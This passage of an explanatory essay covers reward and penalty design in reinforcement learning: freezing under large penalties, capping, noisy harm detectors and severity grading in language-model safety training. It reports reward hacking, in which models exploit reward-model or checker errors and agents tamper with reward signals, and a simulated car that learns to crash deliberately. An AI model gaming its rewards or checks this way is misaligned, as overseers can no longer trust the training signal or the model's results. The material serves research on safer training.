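Early penalties can also teach an agent to stop acting before it has learned the task. Suppose a new warehouse robot has an accident on one trip in five. If a delivery earns a reward of 1 and an accident a penalty of 10, a trip is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average, while waiting is worth 0. A practised robot that has an accident on one trip in 1,000 would average 0.989 per trip, so learning to drive well is worthwhile. But the novice has no experience of driving well and has learned only that trips lose reward.

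Training can raise this robot's average reward by improving its driving, which takes many small corrections, or by making it set out less often, which helps immediately. If the robot sets out at half of its opportunities, it averages −0.6. If it sets out at only one in 100, it averages −0.012, but it then needs 50 times as many opportunities to get the same driving practice. Its driving therefore barely improves, and the few trips it still makes keep losing reward.

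To see how the size of the penalty matters, suppose the accident rate halves with every 1,000 practice trips.

| Penalty | Average reward for a novice's trip | Practice trips before setting out beats waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 1,140 |
| 100 | −19.2 | 4,340 |
| 10,000 | −1,999 | 10,970 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 10,000 means the robot needs about ten times as much practice, but it makes the loss from each early trip about 1,700 times as large. The incentive to stop therefore grows much faster than the amount of practice needed. With a penalty of 1, the robot never has a reason to stop.

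### Starting estimates

How soon the robot stops setting out also depends on its initial value estimates. Suppose it stores these estimates in a table, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If both estimates start at 0, an accident on the first trip lowers the estimate for setting out to −1, and the robot never sets out again.

A common remedy is to start untried actions with high estimates, so the agent keeps trying them until experience lowers the estimates. If the estimate for setting out starts at 5, it falls below 0 after about 16 trips on average. If it starts at 100, it takes about 42. Both are far short of the 1,140 trips the robot needs. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 raises the average from 42 trips to about 4,400, which is enough, but it also slows down everything else the robot learns. With a penalty of 10,000 and the original learning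 rate, a single accident lowers the estimate from 100 to −910.

High starting estimates are harder to maintain in a neural network, because a penalty for one action can also lower the estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried. An untrained network's estimates are often close to 0. If every step gives a negative reward, 0 is higher than any return the agent will receive, so untried actions look attractive, which encourages exploration. But if idling earns a small positive reward, untried actions look worse than idling from the start.

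### Raising the penalties during training

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. They penalized joint torque and joint speed to get smooth, efficient movement. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties were low and stood still when they were high. They explain that standing is a good local minimum when motion is heavily penalized, meaning that any small change to it scores worse, even if a much better policy exists. Moving one leg adds a torque penalty immediately, but the robot gets closer to its commanded speed only when all four legs work together.

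Their solution was a penalty curriculum, which starts with reduced penalties and raises them during training. They multiplied every cost, except those for missing the main objective, by a factor k that started at 0.3. After each training iteration, they updated it by

$$k \leftarrow k^{0.997}$$

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.9 after about 810. The researchers recommend a starting value low enough to keep the robot from standing still early in training, which a designer can check in the first hundred iterations. On the real robot, one controller trained this way followed random commands for five minutes without failing, and another ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. The researchers present the curriculum as a practical fix rather than a controlled comparison, and suspect that many other schedules would work about as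 well.

Unlike a permanent cap, this curriculum keeps the penalties it scales in the same proportion to one another, and they end at nearly full size. But a factor of 0.3 would not help the warehouse robot with a penalty of 10,000. A novice with an accident rate of one in five breaks even at a penalty of 4, so the factor would have to start at about 0.0004. It would also have to rise no faster than the robot's driving improves. A schedule based only on the number of iterations doesn't ensure that, but Knox and colleagues' proposal does, because it raises the crash penalty as the car gets better.

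The agent's initial behaviour also matters. Hwangbo and colleagues had their network choose target positions for the joints, so the untrained robot simply stood. If the network had chosen torques directly, the robot would have fallen many times at the start of training. They considered standing the better starting point, even though high penalties trapped the robot there.

### Making losses count for less

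Another approach is to shrink losses more than gains for the whole of training. *IMPALA* (2018), which presents a system for training agents on many machines at once, does this for DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds. It transforms each reward r into

$$f(r) = 0.3\,\min(\tanh r,\,0) + 5\,\max(\tanh r,\,0)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so no loss can exceed 0.3 and no gain can exceed 5. Near zero, a gain counts about 17 times as much as a loss of the same size.

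For the warehouse robot, the transformation makes a delivery worth 3.81 and an accident worth −0.3, whether the original penalty was 10 or 10,000. A novice's trip is then worth 2.99 on average, so the robot keeps practising. But it would also accept any accident risk below about 93%, compared with 9.1% under the original penalty of 10. The transformation removes the incentive to freeze by removing most of the penalty, which may be acceptable in a game where the worst outcome is a few lost points. The best *IMPALA* agent scored 49.4% on DMLab-30, where 100% means human level on every task, and an older method scored 23.8%. These scores compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the transformation.

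### Crashing early to escape penalties

Designers often discourage idling by giving the agent a small penalty at every step. But if an accident ends the episode, it also ends these penalties, so the agent may learn to cause one deliberately.

*Reward Redesign* describes a project that trained a car to drive in simulated ring-road traffic. The reward penalized deviations from the target speed, a wrong gap to the car ahead, and heavy acceleration or braking, so the best possible reward for a step was 0. With the simulator's own collision avoidance switched off, the car received about −0.5 per step, or about −2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps. A collision added a penalty of 1 and ended the episode. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,450 points of further penalties, so the car learned to crash early.

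Those totals ignore discounting. If driving on costs c per step in a long episode, crashing is the worse choice only when

$$L > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the car loses 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the collision penalty must exceed 50, so capping it below that would make crashing score better than driving on. If the car could learn to drive while losing less than 0.01 per step, even a penalty of 1 would be enough to keep it driving. Like the robot that stops setting out, a car that crashes for this reason has settled on a quick way to lose less reward before learning the skill that would have scored better.

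*Reward Redesign* rejects a larger collision penalty as the solution, because the size needed depends on the episode length and the scale of the other rewards. It proposes making the reward non-negative:

$$r = \frac{\max(J_{\max}-J,\;0)}{J_{\max}}$$

J is the total cost of the step before scaling, and J_max is the highest possible cost, 875.9 with four vehicles. A step that used to give −0.5 now gives 0.94, while a collision gives 0 and loses all later rewards. Those later rewards are worth about 94 at a discount factor of 0.99. The project reports that a safety filter works with the new reward after failing with the old one, but gives no figures.

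Apart from the rescaling, this adds a constant to every step's reward. Unlike in the endless tasks that Wan and colleagues studied, the constant can change the best policy here, because an agent that crashes stops receiving it. Adding 1 per step at a discount factor of 0.99 is like adding about 100 to the penalty for any accident that ends the episode. If a designer adds too much, an agent early in training that was crashing on purpose may stand still instead.

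### Clipping negative totals

A related fix, common in training walking robots, is to set the total reward for a step to zero whenever it would be negative. With no negative totals, a robot can't gain anything by falling over early. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated ANYmal robots with a reward that combines nine terms, including rewards for following commands and penalties for bouncing, high torques and collisions. Their training code, legged_gym, includes this fix as an option. The *legged robot config* documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a related library, lists the option as on by default.

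The option, which raises negative totals to 0, doesn't necessarily stop a robot from freezing. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second. Using the published weights, and ignoring the smaller terms and the common factor for the length of a step, a robot that stands still earns about 0.11 for its speed and 0.5 for not turning, or 0.61 in total. A clumsy robot that reaches half the commanded speed earns 0.57 and 0.5, but loses 1.44 if it bounces up and down at 0.6 metres per second. The option raises its total from −0.37 to 0, which narrows the gap, but standing still scores better either way.

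Clipping the total can also remove an accident penalty. If the warehouse robot has an accident, its reward for that step becomes 0, the same as for waiting, instead of −10, so the reward no longer discourages risky trips. To prevent this, a designer could clip the ordinary terms first and then add the accident penalty.

Rudin and colleagues also had to handle episodes that end because time runs out. The robot can't observe how much time is left, so without a correction it would learn that rewards sometimes stop for no reason. At a timeout, they add the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, but they add nothing after a fall. This correction raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%. The ring-road researchers tried the same correction for collisions, so that a crash no longer cancelled the expected future penalties, but concluded that it added complexity without fixing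 the underlying incentive.

### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares agents that received a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for every step outside a permitted region. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path and stay in its lane. In the other, a drone had to fly a vertical loop and stay below a ceiling. Both paths were designed to leave the permitted region, so following either one exactly would incur penalties. The table also includes the paper's own method, PS2-RL, which corrects unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The paper reports tracking errors rather than returns, but the task reward falls as these errors grow.

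| Task | Agent | Episodes with no violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |

Each row covers ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. For the vehicle, the error is the sideways distance from the path.

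The penalty of 1,000 made the agents much safer without paralysing them. The agent's error was 1.11 metres, compared with about 1.8 metres for a vehicle that ignored the path and drove straight down its lane, so the agent was still following the path to some extent. But it was over-cautious and missed a better policy. PS2-RL also had no violations, and it tracked position, speed and heading more closely, so it would almost certainly have scored higher even with the penalty of 1,000. PS2-RL did have an exact model of how the vehicle moves, which made such a policy easier to find.

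For the vehicle, a penalty of 1 was too small to make staying in the lane optimal. Where the path runs farthest outside the lane, by 0.7 metres, staying inside loses about 7.6 in task reward per step. The other penalty was more than 100 times that loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether a penalty of 10 or 20 would have kept the vehicle in its lane with less over-caution.

Yun and colleagues started the penalized drones from a policy that had already learned to fly the loop without penalties, both to avoid poor early exploration and to match the start they gave PS2-RL. Their results therefore can't show whether an untrained drone would have frozen. The vehicle, however, started untrained and didn't freeze with a penalty of 1,000. One likely reason is that it lost reward at every step when it ignored the path, but could avoid the penalty by staying near the middle of the lane. Similarly,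 the half-cheetah that Wagener and colleagues trained learned to be safe sooner with larger penalties. Freezing is a greater danger when an inexperienced agent incurs the penalty on most attempts and loses little reward by doing nothing.

### Is it the reward or the training?

When an agent idles, the designer needs to know whether idling is optimal or training has missed a better policy. The easiest test is to take a competent policy, perhaps one written by hand or trained without the penalty, and calculate its average return under the full reward. If it scores higher than idling, idling isn't optimal. Such a comparison showed that the language model Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 had missed a better policy. If the competent policy scores lower, the test is less conclusive, because a more skilled policy might still beat idling.

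The designer can restart training from the competent policy. If the agent keeps working and still scores better than it would by idling, poor exploration probably caused the original freeze, and a penalty curriculum or a competent starting policy may be enough to fix it. If the agent drifts back to idling, the reward is more likely the cause. For example, a warehouse robot with an accident rate of one in 1,000 should keep delivering with a penalty of 10 but stop with a penalty of 10,000.

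Two faults in training can make a restarted agent drift back to idling even when the reward is fine. First, many algorithms add randomness to actions so that the agent explores. If this raises the robot's accident rate from 0.1% to 15%, a trip with an accident penalty of 10 is worth −0.65, and the robot will learn to wait. The designer can check for this by scoring the competent policy with the randomness included. Second, an untrained critic's wrong predictions can ruin a good policy in the first few updates. Training the critic on the competent policy's experience before letting the policy change reduces that risk.

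## What is lost when a penalty is capped?

A lower penalty can keep an unskilled robot practising, but a cap also changes which accidents a skilled robot chooses to risk. Suppose the warehouse robot can take two routes that are equally good apart from the accidents that could happen on them. The designer rates a damaged parcel at 10 and an injured worker at 10,000, as before.

| | Route A | Route B |
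|---|---|---|
| Accident | Damaged parcel | Injured worker |
| Chance per trip | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss at full severity | 0.2 | 100 |
| Expected loss with a cap of 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Without the cap, the robot takes route A. With the cap, both accidents carry a penalty of 10, so it takes route B, which has fewer accidents. Over 10,000 trips, it injures about 100 workers to avoid damaging about 200 parcels. Better training wouldn't help, because route B is optimal under the capped rewards.

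A cap just above 20 would fix this particular choice, since 1% of 20 is 0.2. But the cap has to be higher if injuries are rarer. If the chance of an injury on route B is p, the robot chooses route A only when the recorded penalty for an injury satisfies

$$L > \frac{0.2}{p}$$

If the chance of an injury is 0.1%, L must exceed 200, and at 0.01% it must exceed 2,000. Route A remains the better choice until the chance falls to 0.002%, where the threshold reaches the full 10,000. A designer who tests a cap only on common accidents could therefore miss the errors it causes when accidents are rare.

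The cap also removes the reason to limit the damage once an accident is unavoidable. If the robot is going too fast to stop, it could swerve into a shelf and break a parcel instead of hitting a worker. With a cap of 10, both outcomes carry the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to swerve.

### Would a risk-averse agent choose better?

One possible remedy is to make the agent give more weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this by averaging the return over only the worst share α of outcomes:

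$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(G)\,du$$

Here q_u(G) is the u-quantile of the return, so q_0.01(G) is the cutoff for the worst 1% of returns. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected return, and a smaller α makes the agent more risk-averse. Leaving out the reward for the delivery, CVaR has the following values for the two routes.

| Worst share of trips | A, capped | B, capped | A, full severity | B, full severity |
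|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −100 |
| 10% | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1,000 |
| 2% | −10 | −5 | −10 | −5,000 |
| 1% | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10,000 |

Route A scores better in every row at full severity, but with the cap, route B scores better or ties. Over the worst 2% of trips, every trip on route A has an accident but only half of those on route B do, so B looks better, at −5 against −10. Over the worst 1% or any smaller share, the routes tie at −10.

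No other form of risk aversion would make the capped robot prefer route A. Route B is no more likely than route A to produce a recorded loss of any given size or larger, so any objective that prefers smaller losses must rank B at least as high as A. The cap makes all losses beyond it look the same to the robot, which removes the information it would need to be more cautious about the worst ones.

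Risk aversion does make a capped agent more careful overall. If the robot earns 1 for a delivery and considers only its worst 1% of trips, it will wait rather than take route B. But it will also refuse a trip with a 1% chance of damaging a parcel, even though that trip is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 on average when the damage is penalized at its full severity. The designer can therefore protect the workers this way only by making the robot over-cautious about parcels.

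### When a cap does no harm

A cap loses no distinctions if all the outcomes it affects are equally bad. This is the case, for example, in a task where the only serious accident is a fall that always destroys the robot.

A cap can also give very different outcomes the same penalty without affecting behaviour, as long as no available choice trades one against another. If driving slowly halves both the 2% chance of damaging a parcel and a 0.1% chance of injuring a worker, it is safer whether or not the designer caps the penalty. Similarly, if a third route had no accidents and was just as fast, the robot would take it under either set of penalties. The deterministic threshold of Massiani and colleagues didn't depend on severity because an agent that can avoid every failure with certainty never has to choose between failures.

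In both cases, the cap must still be high enough for the capped penalty to outweigh deliveries and minor accidents. Halving the risks by driving slowly reduces the expected penalty by 5.1 per trip at full severity, but by only 0.105 with a cap of 10. If driving slowly also means losing a fifth of a delivery, the robot with the capped penalty will drive fast.

Giving every unsafe outcome the same penalty, however large, causes the same problem as a cap. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate a penalty large enough to minimize the risk of an unsafe ending. They acknowledge that their method treats every such ending as maximally unsafe, which makes their agents very risk-averse, even though breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby. As future work, they suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each degree of harm. In the earlier example, where any penalty above 2,500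 was enough, a designer could keep that penalty for hitting the baby and use a thousandth of it for breaking the vase. The agent might then accept some avoidable risk to vases, which is presumably what the designer wants.

### What if the harm signal is wrong?

So far, the robot has received the penalty only when it actually injured someone. In practice, the penalty depends on a detector, and detectors make errors. These errors give designers a better reason to cap penalties than the size of the numbers alone.

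Suppose the detector reports an injury on 0.1% of harmless deliveries. With a penalty of 10,000, these false alarms subtract an average of 10 from the reward for each delivery. A delivery adds only 1, so a robot that never injures anyone will learn to stay parked. With a penalty of 10, the false alarms subtract an average of 0.01 and the robot keeps working. The cap limits how much one faulty signal can distort the total reward.

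However, a cap doesn't help the robot tell false alarms from real injuries. Suppose one aisle is safe, but a reflection there sets off the detector on 0.1% of trips. In another aisle, the robot injures someone on 0.05% of trips, and there are no false alarms. At the full penalty, the expected losses are 10 and 5, and with the cap they are 0.01 and 0.005. The robot prefers the dangerous aisle with or without the cap, because the cap shrinks the penalties for false alarms and real injuries by the same factor.

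If the designer knows how often the detector errs, it's possible to correct for the errors instead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive such a correction for the automatic checkers that score language models' answers in training. Applied to the injury detector, with a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, it replaces the alarm signal x (1 for an alarm, 0 for none) with

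$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-f}{1-f-m}$$

If the detector never misses an injury, an alarm still carries a penalty of 10,000, but each delivery without an alarm now earns a bonus of about 10. On harmless deliveries, the bonuses cancel out the false-alarm penalties on average, so the robot gains nothing by staying parked.

The correction removes the bias but leaves the noise. The standard deviation on harmless deliveries is still about 316, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 would take around 10 million deliveries. The correction also requires an accurate value for f. If the designer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.05% when it is really 0.1%, false alarms still lower the average reward by about 5 per delivery, compared with 0.005 if the penalty is also capped at 10. Cai and colleagues point out that normalizing rewards within a group, as many language-model training methods do, can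 cancel the correction entirely. They avoid this by applying the correction after normalization.

The designer could also scale the penalty by the probability that the alarm is real. If one delivery in 10,000 injures someone and the detector catches every injury, about 10 out of 11 alarms are false. The average severity per alarm is then about 10,000/11, or 909, and a penalty of that size gives the correct average loss of 1 per delivery. The detector's errors justify reducing the penalty to 909 here, which is still far above a cap of 10. But a fixed penalty of 909 would be about ten times too low on a route where 1% of trips injure someone, because most alarms there would be real. Ideally, the detector would report a probability for each trip, and the designer would multiply it by the severity.

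### Errors in automated judges

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models, and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker wrongly accepts a constant share of bad answers, that share cancels out when training compares each answer with its group's average. A harm detector's constant false-alarm rate would also cancel out when the robot compares two routes, but not when it compares driving with waiting, because a parked robot doesn't set off the alarm.

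The worst results come from checker errors that a model can learn to trigger. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a working checker. Rewards in this research are typically 0 or 1, so they were already tightly bounded. Cai and colleagues say that many designers use such rewards to discourage models from gaming the checker.

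Missed harms need a different remedy from false alarms, because they already make the expected penalty too small and a cap does not correct that. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. On one set of human-labelled responses, it confidently passed 30 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When they used the judge's probability as a reward, the amount of harm it confidently missed shrank during training. When they converted the same judge's output to 0 or 1, that amount grew in both runs. This limited evidence suggests that discarding gradations in a harm signal can make training less safe, even when the signal is imperfect.

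### Grading severity in language-model training

OpenAI has used a reward that partly reflects severity. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. One model scores the response's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety s from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

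$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully compliant response gets a safety score of 1, borderline or minor violations get intermediate scores, and "severe or definitive" violations get 0. The penalty is proportional to severity, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, only until the score reaches 0. A clear violation that helps with a petty scam and one that gives working instructions for a biological weapon can both receive 0.

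The floor also limits how cautious the model has reason to be. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, and a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.5 with no risk of a violation. If the model is unsure whether the full answer will get a safety score of 1 or 0, the full answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a 0 is below 50%, whether the violation would involve the scam or the weapon.

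The trained models did fail less severely. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, but Yuan and colleagues saw a similar shift in a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training. The intermediate safety scores are a plausible cause, since they reward a model for making a violation less serious. But the comparison changed both the example answers and the reward, so it can't show how much the grading contributed.

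Other training methods distinguish less between degrees of harm. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a harmful prompt earns a safety reward of up to 1.5, and any unsafe answer earns 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose harm score is above a threshold. It trains that score on binary labels, harmful or harmless, on the grounds that scores learned from comparisons can mark a safe response as unsafe merely because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. But a score trained on binary labels mainly reflects how likely a response is to be harmful, not how bad the harm would be.

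A scale with more levels can have the same gap. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades responses from 1 to 5 by how completely they fulfil a harmful request. A response that supplies a requested slur and one that supplies working malware can both get a 5, because the scale doesn't rank requests by severity.

Designers can train models to rank harms. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested how well several models could identify which of two responses was the less severe violation. The paper's own model was the most accurate, mainly because its training data included examples ordered by severity. The test pairs were built in much the same way as the training data, so the results don't show how well the model would rank new kinds of harm. A ranking also wouldn't be enough to choose between the two warehouse routes, because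 the choice depends on how much worse an injury is than a damaged parcel. If an injury were only 1.5 times worse, rather than a thousand times, route B would be the better choice.

### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains a language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors and raise its score while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should bound the reward to prevent this, because very high scores often have little to do with quality and make it harder for the critic to learn.

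The method subtracts a reference response's score from a response's score, then passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's, after adjusting for length. The trained model won 0.1% of the time with the original reward and 70.8% with the sigmoid.

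When Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of a running average, the win rate was 0%, even though clipping also bounds the reward. Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%, so the shape of the transformation evidently matters as well as the bound. The sigmoid's benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic, and less clear for one of the four base models.

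These experiments support a ceiling on high scores more than a floor under low ones. In the most direct test of bounds, only the ceiling varied, and lowering it reduced reward hacking. The sigmoid flattens both ends. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed taking the logarithm of the sigmoid, which flattens only the top.

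| Score relative to the reference | Sigmoid | Log of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

The sigmoid gives a response 10 points below the reference almost the same reward as one 5 points below it. Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid keeps the two rewards about 5 apart. Wang and colleagues add these log-sigmoid scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The ceiling on each score helps protect against harm, because helpfulness above the reference can add at most 0.69 to the total, while a response that falls 5 points below the harmlessness reference loses about 4.3.

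In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the logarithmic version won 47.6% of the time and didn't stop reward hacking, so bounding the reward at both ends worked better. But that test measured the general quality of answers and included no catastrophe whose severity a floor might have hidden. A reward model trained on comparisons may not measure severity even without a cap. Its scores reflect how reliably people prefer one response to another, so a useless answer that everyone rejects can score as low as a dangerous one.

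Two further studies give mixed evidence on whether bounds prevent exploitation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model a bonus when the likelihood of its response falls within a set range. Removing the upper limit allowed the model to inflate the likelihood, and the quality score of its responses fell to 3.51, compared with 4.01 with both limits in place. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward for satisfying three simulated needs, with a strict limit on how much an agent could collect per episode. Agents still learned to tamper with the reward signal in both tasks.

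In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose leaving extreme rewards unbounded and changing another part of the training objective. Designers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This KL penalty can fail when a rare response has an enormous score. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one response a score of a million, and the response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The expected reward rises from about 1 to about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, the Rényi divergence, which increases more under such changes. One version of it is about 0.69 in this example, more than 100 times the KL divergence.

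This reason for a bound applies less to penalties. If the rare response has a score of *minus* a million, the model can stop producing it at a KL divergence of about 0.000001, and the rest of its behaviour hardly has to change.

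## Can severity be kept without the instability?

Capping the penalty changes the reward and discards information about severity. Several methods instead leave the warehouse robot's injury penalty at 10,000 and change how the agent learns from it.

### Normalising the targets

Pop-Art, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, lets a network work with numbers of ordinary size whatever the scale of its targets. The last layer turns the network's features h into w·h + b, and the value estimate is

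$$V = \sigma\,(w\cdot h + b) + \mu$$

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. For each new target Y, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It moves the mean and the mean square ν a fraction β of the way towards the new data, so that μ becomes (1 − β)μ + βY and ν becomes (1 − β)ν + βY². Then it sets σ to √(ν − μ²).
2. It multiplies w by σ_old/σ_new and adjusts b to match, so that every value estimate stays exactly where it was.
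3. It trains the network on the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and β is 0.0001 when the robot injures someone, producing a target of −10,000. The update moves μ to −1 and σ to 100, so the network trains on a normalised target of about −100. A penalty of a million would also give about −100, because no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ turns it back into ordinary units, so the severity is kept.

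In the binary-number test, with its occasional target of 65,535, van Hasselt and colleagues found that normalising without the second step gave much higher errors than full Pop-Art. Each large target changed σ and μ, which shifted the predictions for all the small numbers and caused large errors after every spike. This version worked best with β at 0.0001, so that the scale hardly moved. Full Pop-Art worked best with β at about 0.3, which limits normalised targets to about 1.5.

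However, the test is easier than learning about accidents, because the large target always came with the same input, sixteen ones, which no small number shares. That resembles a shortcut that is certain to injure a worker. The test is only weak evidence about a route that injures someone on one trip in 10,000 and looks the same on the other 9,999.

On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues removed clipping from a later variant of DQN and added Pop-Art. The new agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose from 2,711 to 4,964. In Time Pilot, the score fell from 8,339 to 4,870. The Pop-Art agent went straight for the valuable mothership, which advanced it to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which earned more in the long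 run. They partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents short-sighted. Most of these games test large gains rather than large penalties. In Skiing, where even the human tester scored −4,337, Pop-Art scored −13,585 against −9,022 with clipping, but a single game is weak evidence.

### When the scale jumps within a task

Once σ has jumped to 100, a difference of 1 between two routes becomes 0.01 on the network's scale, much as in the earlier normalised batch. The Pop-Art paper shows that its method is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with the lower layers' updates divided by σ². The last layer therefore still learns from ordinary errors at full speed, but the lower layers learn from them 10,000 times more slowly than before the injury. The robot can re-weight the features it has, but it almost stops learning new ones that would tell the two routes apart.

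The equivalence also means the injury penalty moves the last layer as far as it would have without Pop-Art. Pop-Art stops updates from growing with the square of the penalty, but the estimate is no less noisy, and a penalty for driving on can still lower the estimate for braking.

Dann and Thangarajah built a game to test such jumps. *Ponglantis* starts as Pong, with rewards of 1 and −1. Once the player has scored 10 points, it switches to another game, Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress past the Pong phase, probably because the Atlantis rewards shrank the signals it needed to keep playing Pong well. An agent with squashed targets eventually got some way into Atlantis. In *Exponential Pong*, where the reward doubles with every point, both agents essentially failed.

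Schaul and colleagues' return-based scaling should have a similar weakness. It divides every error by a single divisor, whose square is at least the variance of the rewards. With one injury in 10,000 trips, the divisor is about 100, so an ordinary error of 1 shrinks to 0.01. If the first injury happens within the first 100 trips, the divisor rises to about 1,000 and falls only as safe trips accumulate, because the method computes it from all the data the agent has seen.

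Dann and Thangarajah's alternative splits each reward into parts of size at most 1 and learns a separate return for each part. The parts have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fill in order, so a reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875 (1 + 2 + 3.5). A penalty of 10,000 fills thirteen parts and 22% of a fourteenth. The agent multiplies each predicted return by its part's weight and adds the results to recover the full value. Because this is a weighted sum, it also preserves averages, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of the penalty still counts as −1 on average.

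This agent made much more progress in both games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat the other two agents in three and did worse than one of them in one. But the designer has to fix the number of parts in advance. Fourteen parts cover penalties up to 16,383, and the method would treat any larger penalty as 16,383, so penalties are still capped, though at a high value. Errors also grow when the agent recombines the parts. The fourteenth part stands for 8,192, so an error of 0.001 in its predicted return is as large as the reward for about eight deliveries.

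### Squashing when outcomes are uncertain

Pohlen and colleagues prove that squashing value estimates leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic world. Each action there has only one possible outcome, so undoing the squashing recovers the original value. When outcomes vary, the network learns the average of the squashed values, and undoing the squashing on that average doesn't give the average of the original values.

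For rare disasters, the agent greatly underestimates the expected penalty. A 1 in 10,000 chance of −10,000 has a mean of −1. Symlog turns −10,000 into −9.21, so the squashed values average −0.00092. The inverse curve turns that into about −0.0009, which is more than 1,000 times too small. The square-root curve, with ε at 0.01 as in the experiments of Pohlen and colleagues, gives −0.039, which is about 25 times too small.

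Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may converge to different values when outcomes are random. They prove convergence only for discount factors below a limit, which is about 0.02 for their curve, but they used 0.999. Dann and Thangarajah add that a logarithmic curve doesn't meet the proof's conditions at any discount factor, because its inverse gets steeper without limit. When symlog's output is near −9.21, an error of 0.1 in that output is an error of about 1,000 in ordinary units.

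The agent that introduced squashing still beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, and a version with Pop-Art in place of squashing did significantly worse in a shorter comparison. The Atari agent *Agent57* (2020) also uses squashed updates. Atari games involve little chance, which may be why the error doesn't visibly hurt performance there.

It's less clear that squashing kept training stable. When Pohlen and colleagues removed it in a test on six games, the agent scored much worse but remained stable. Performance collapsed when they removed a different component, a term in the loss that discourages each update from changing the estimate for the next state.

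### Predicting a probability for each value

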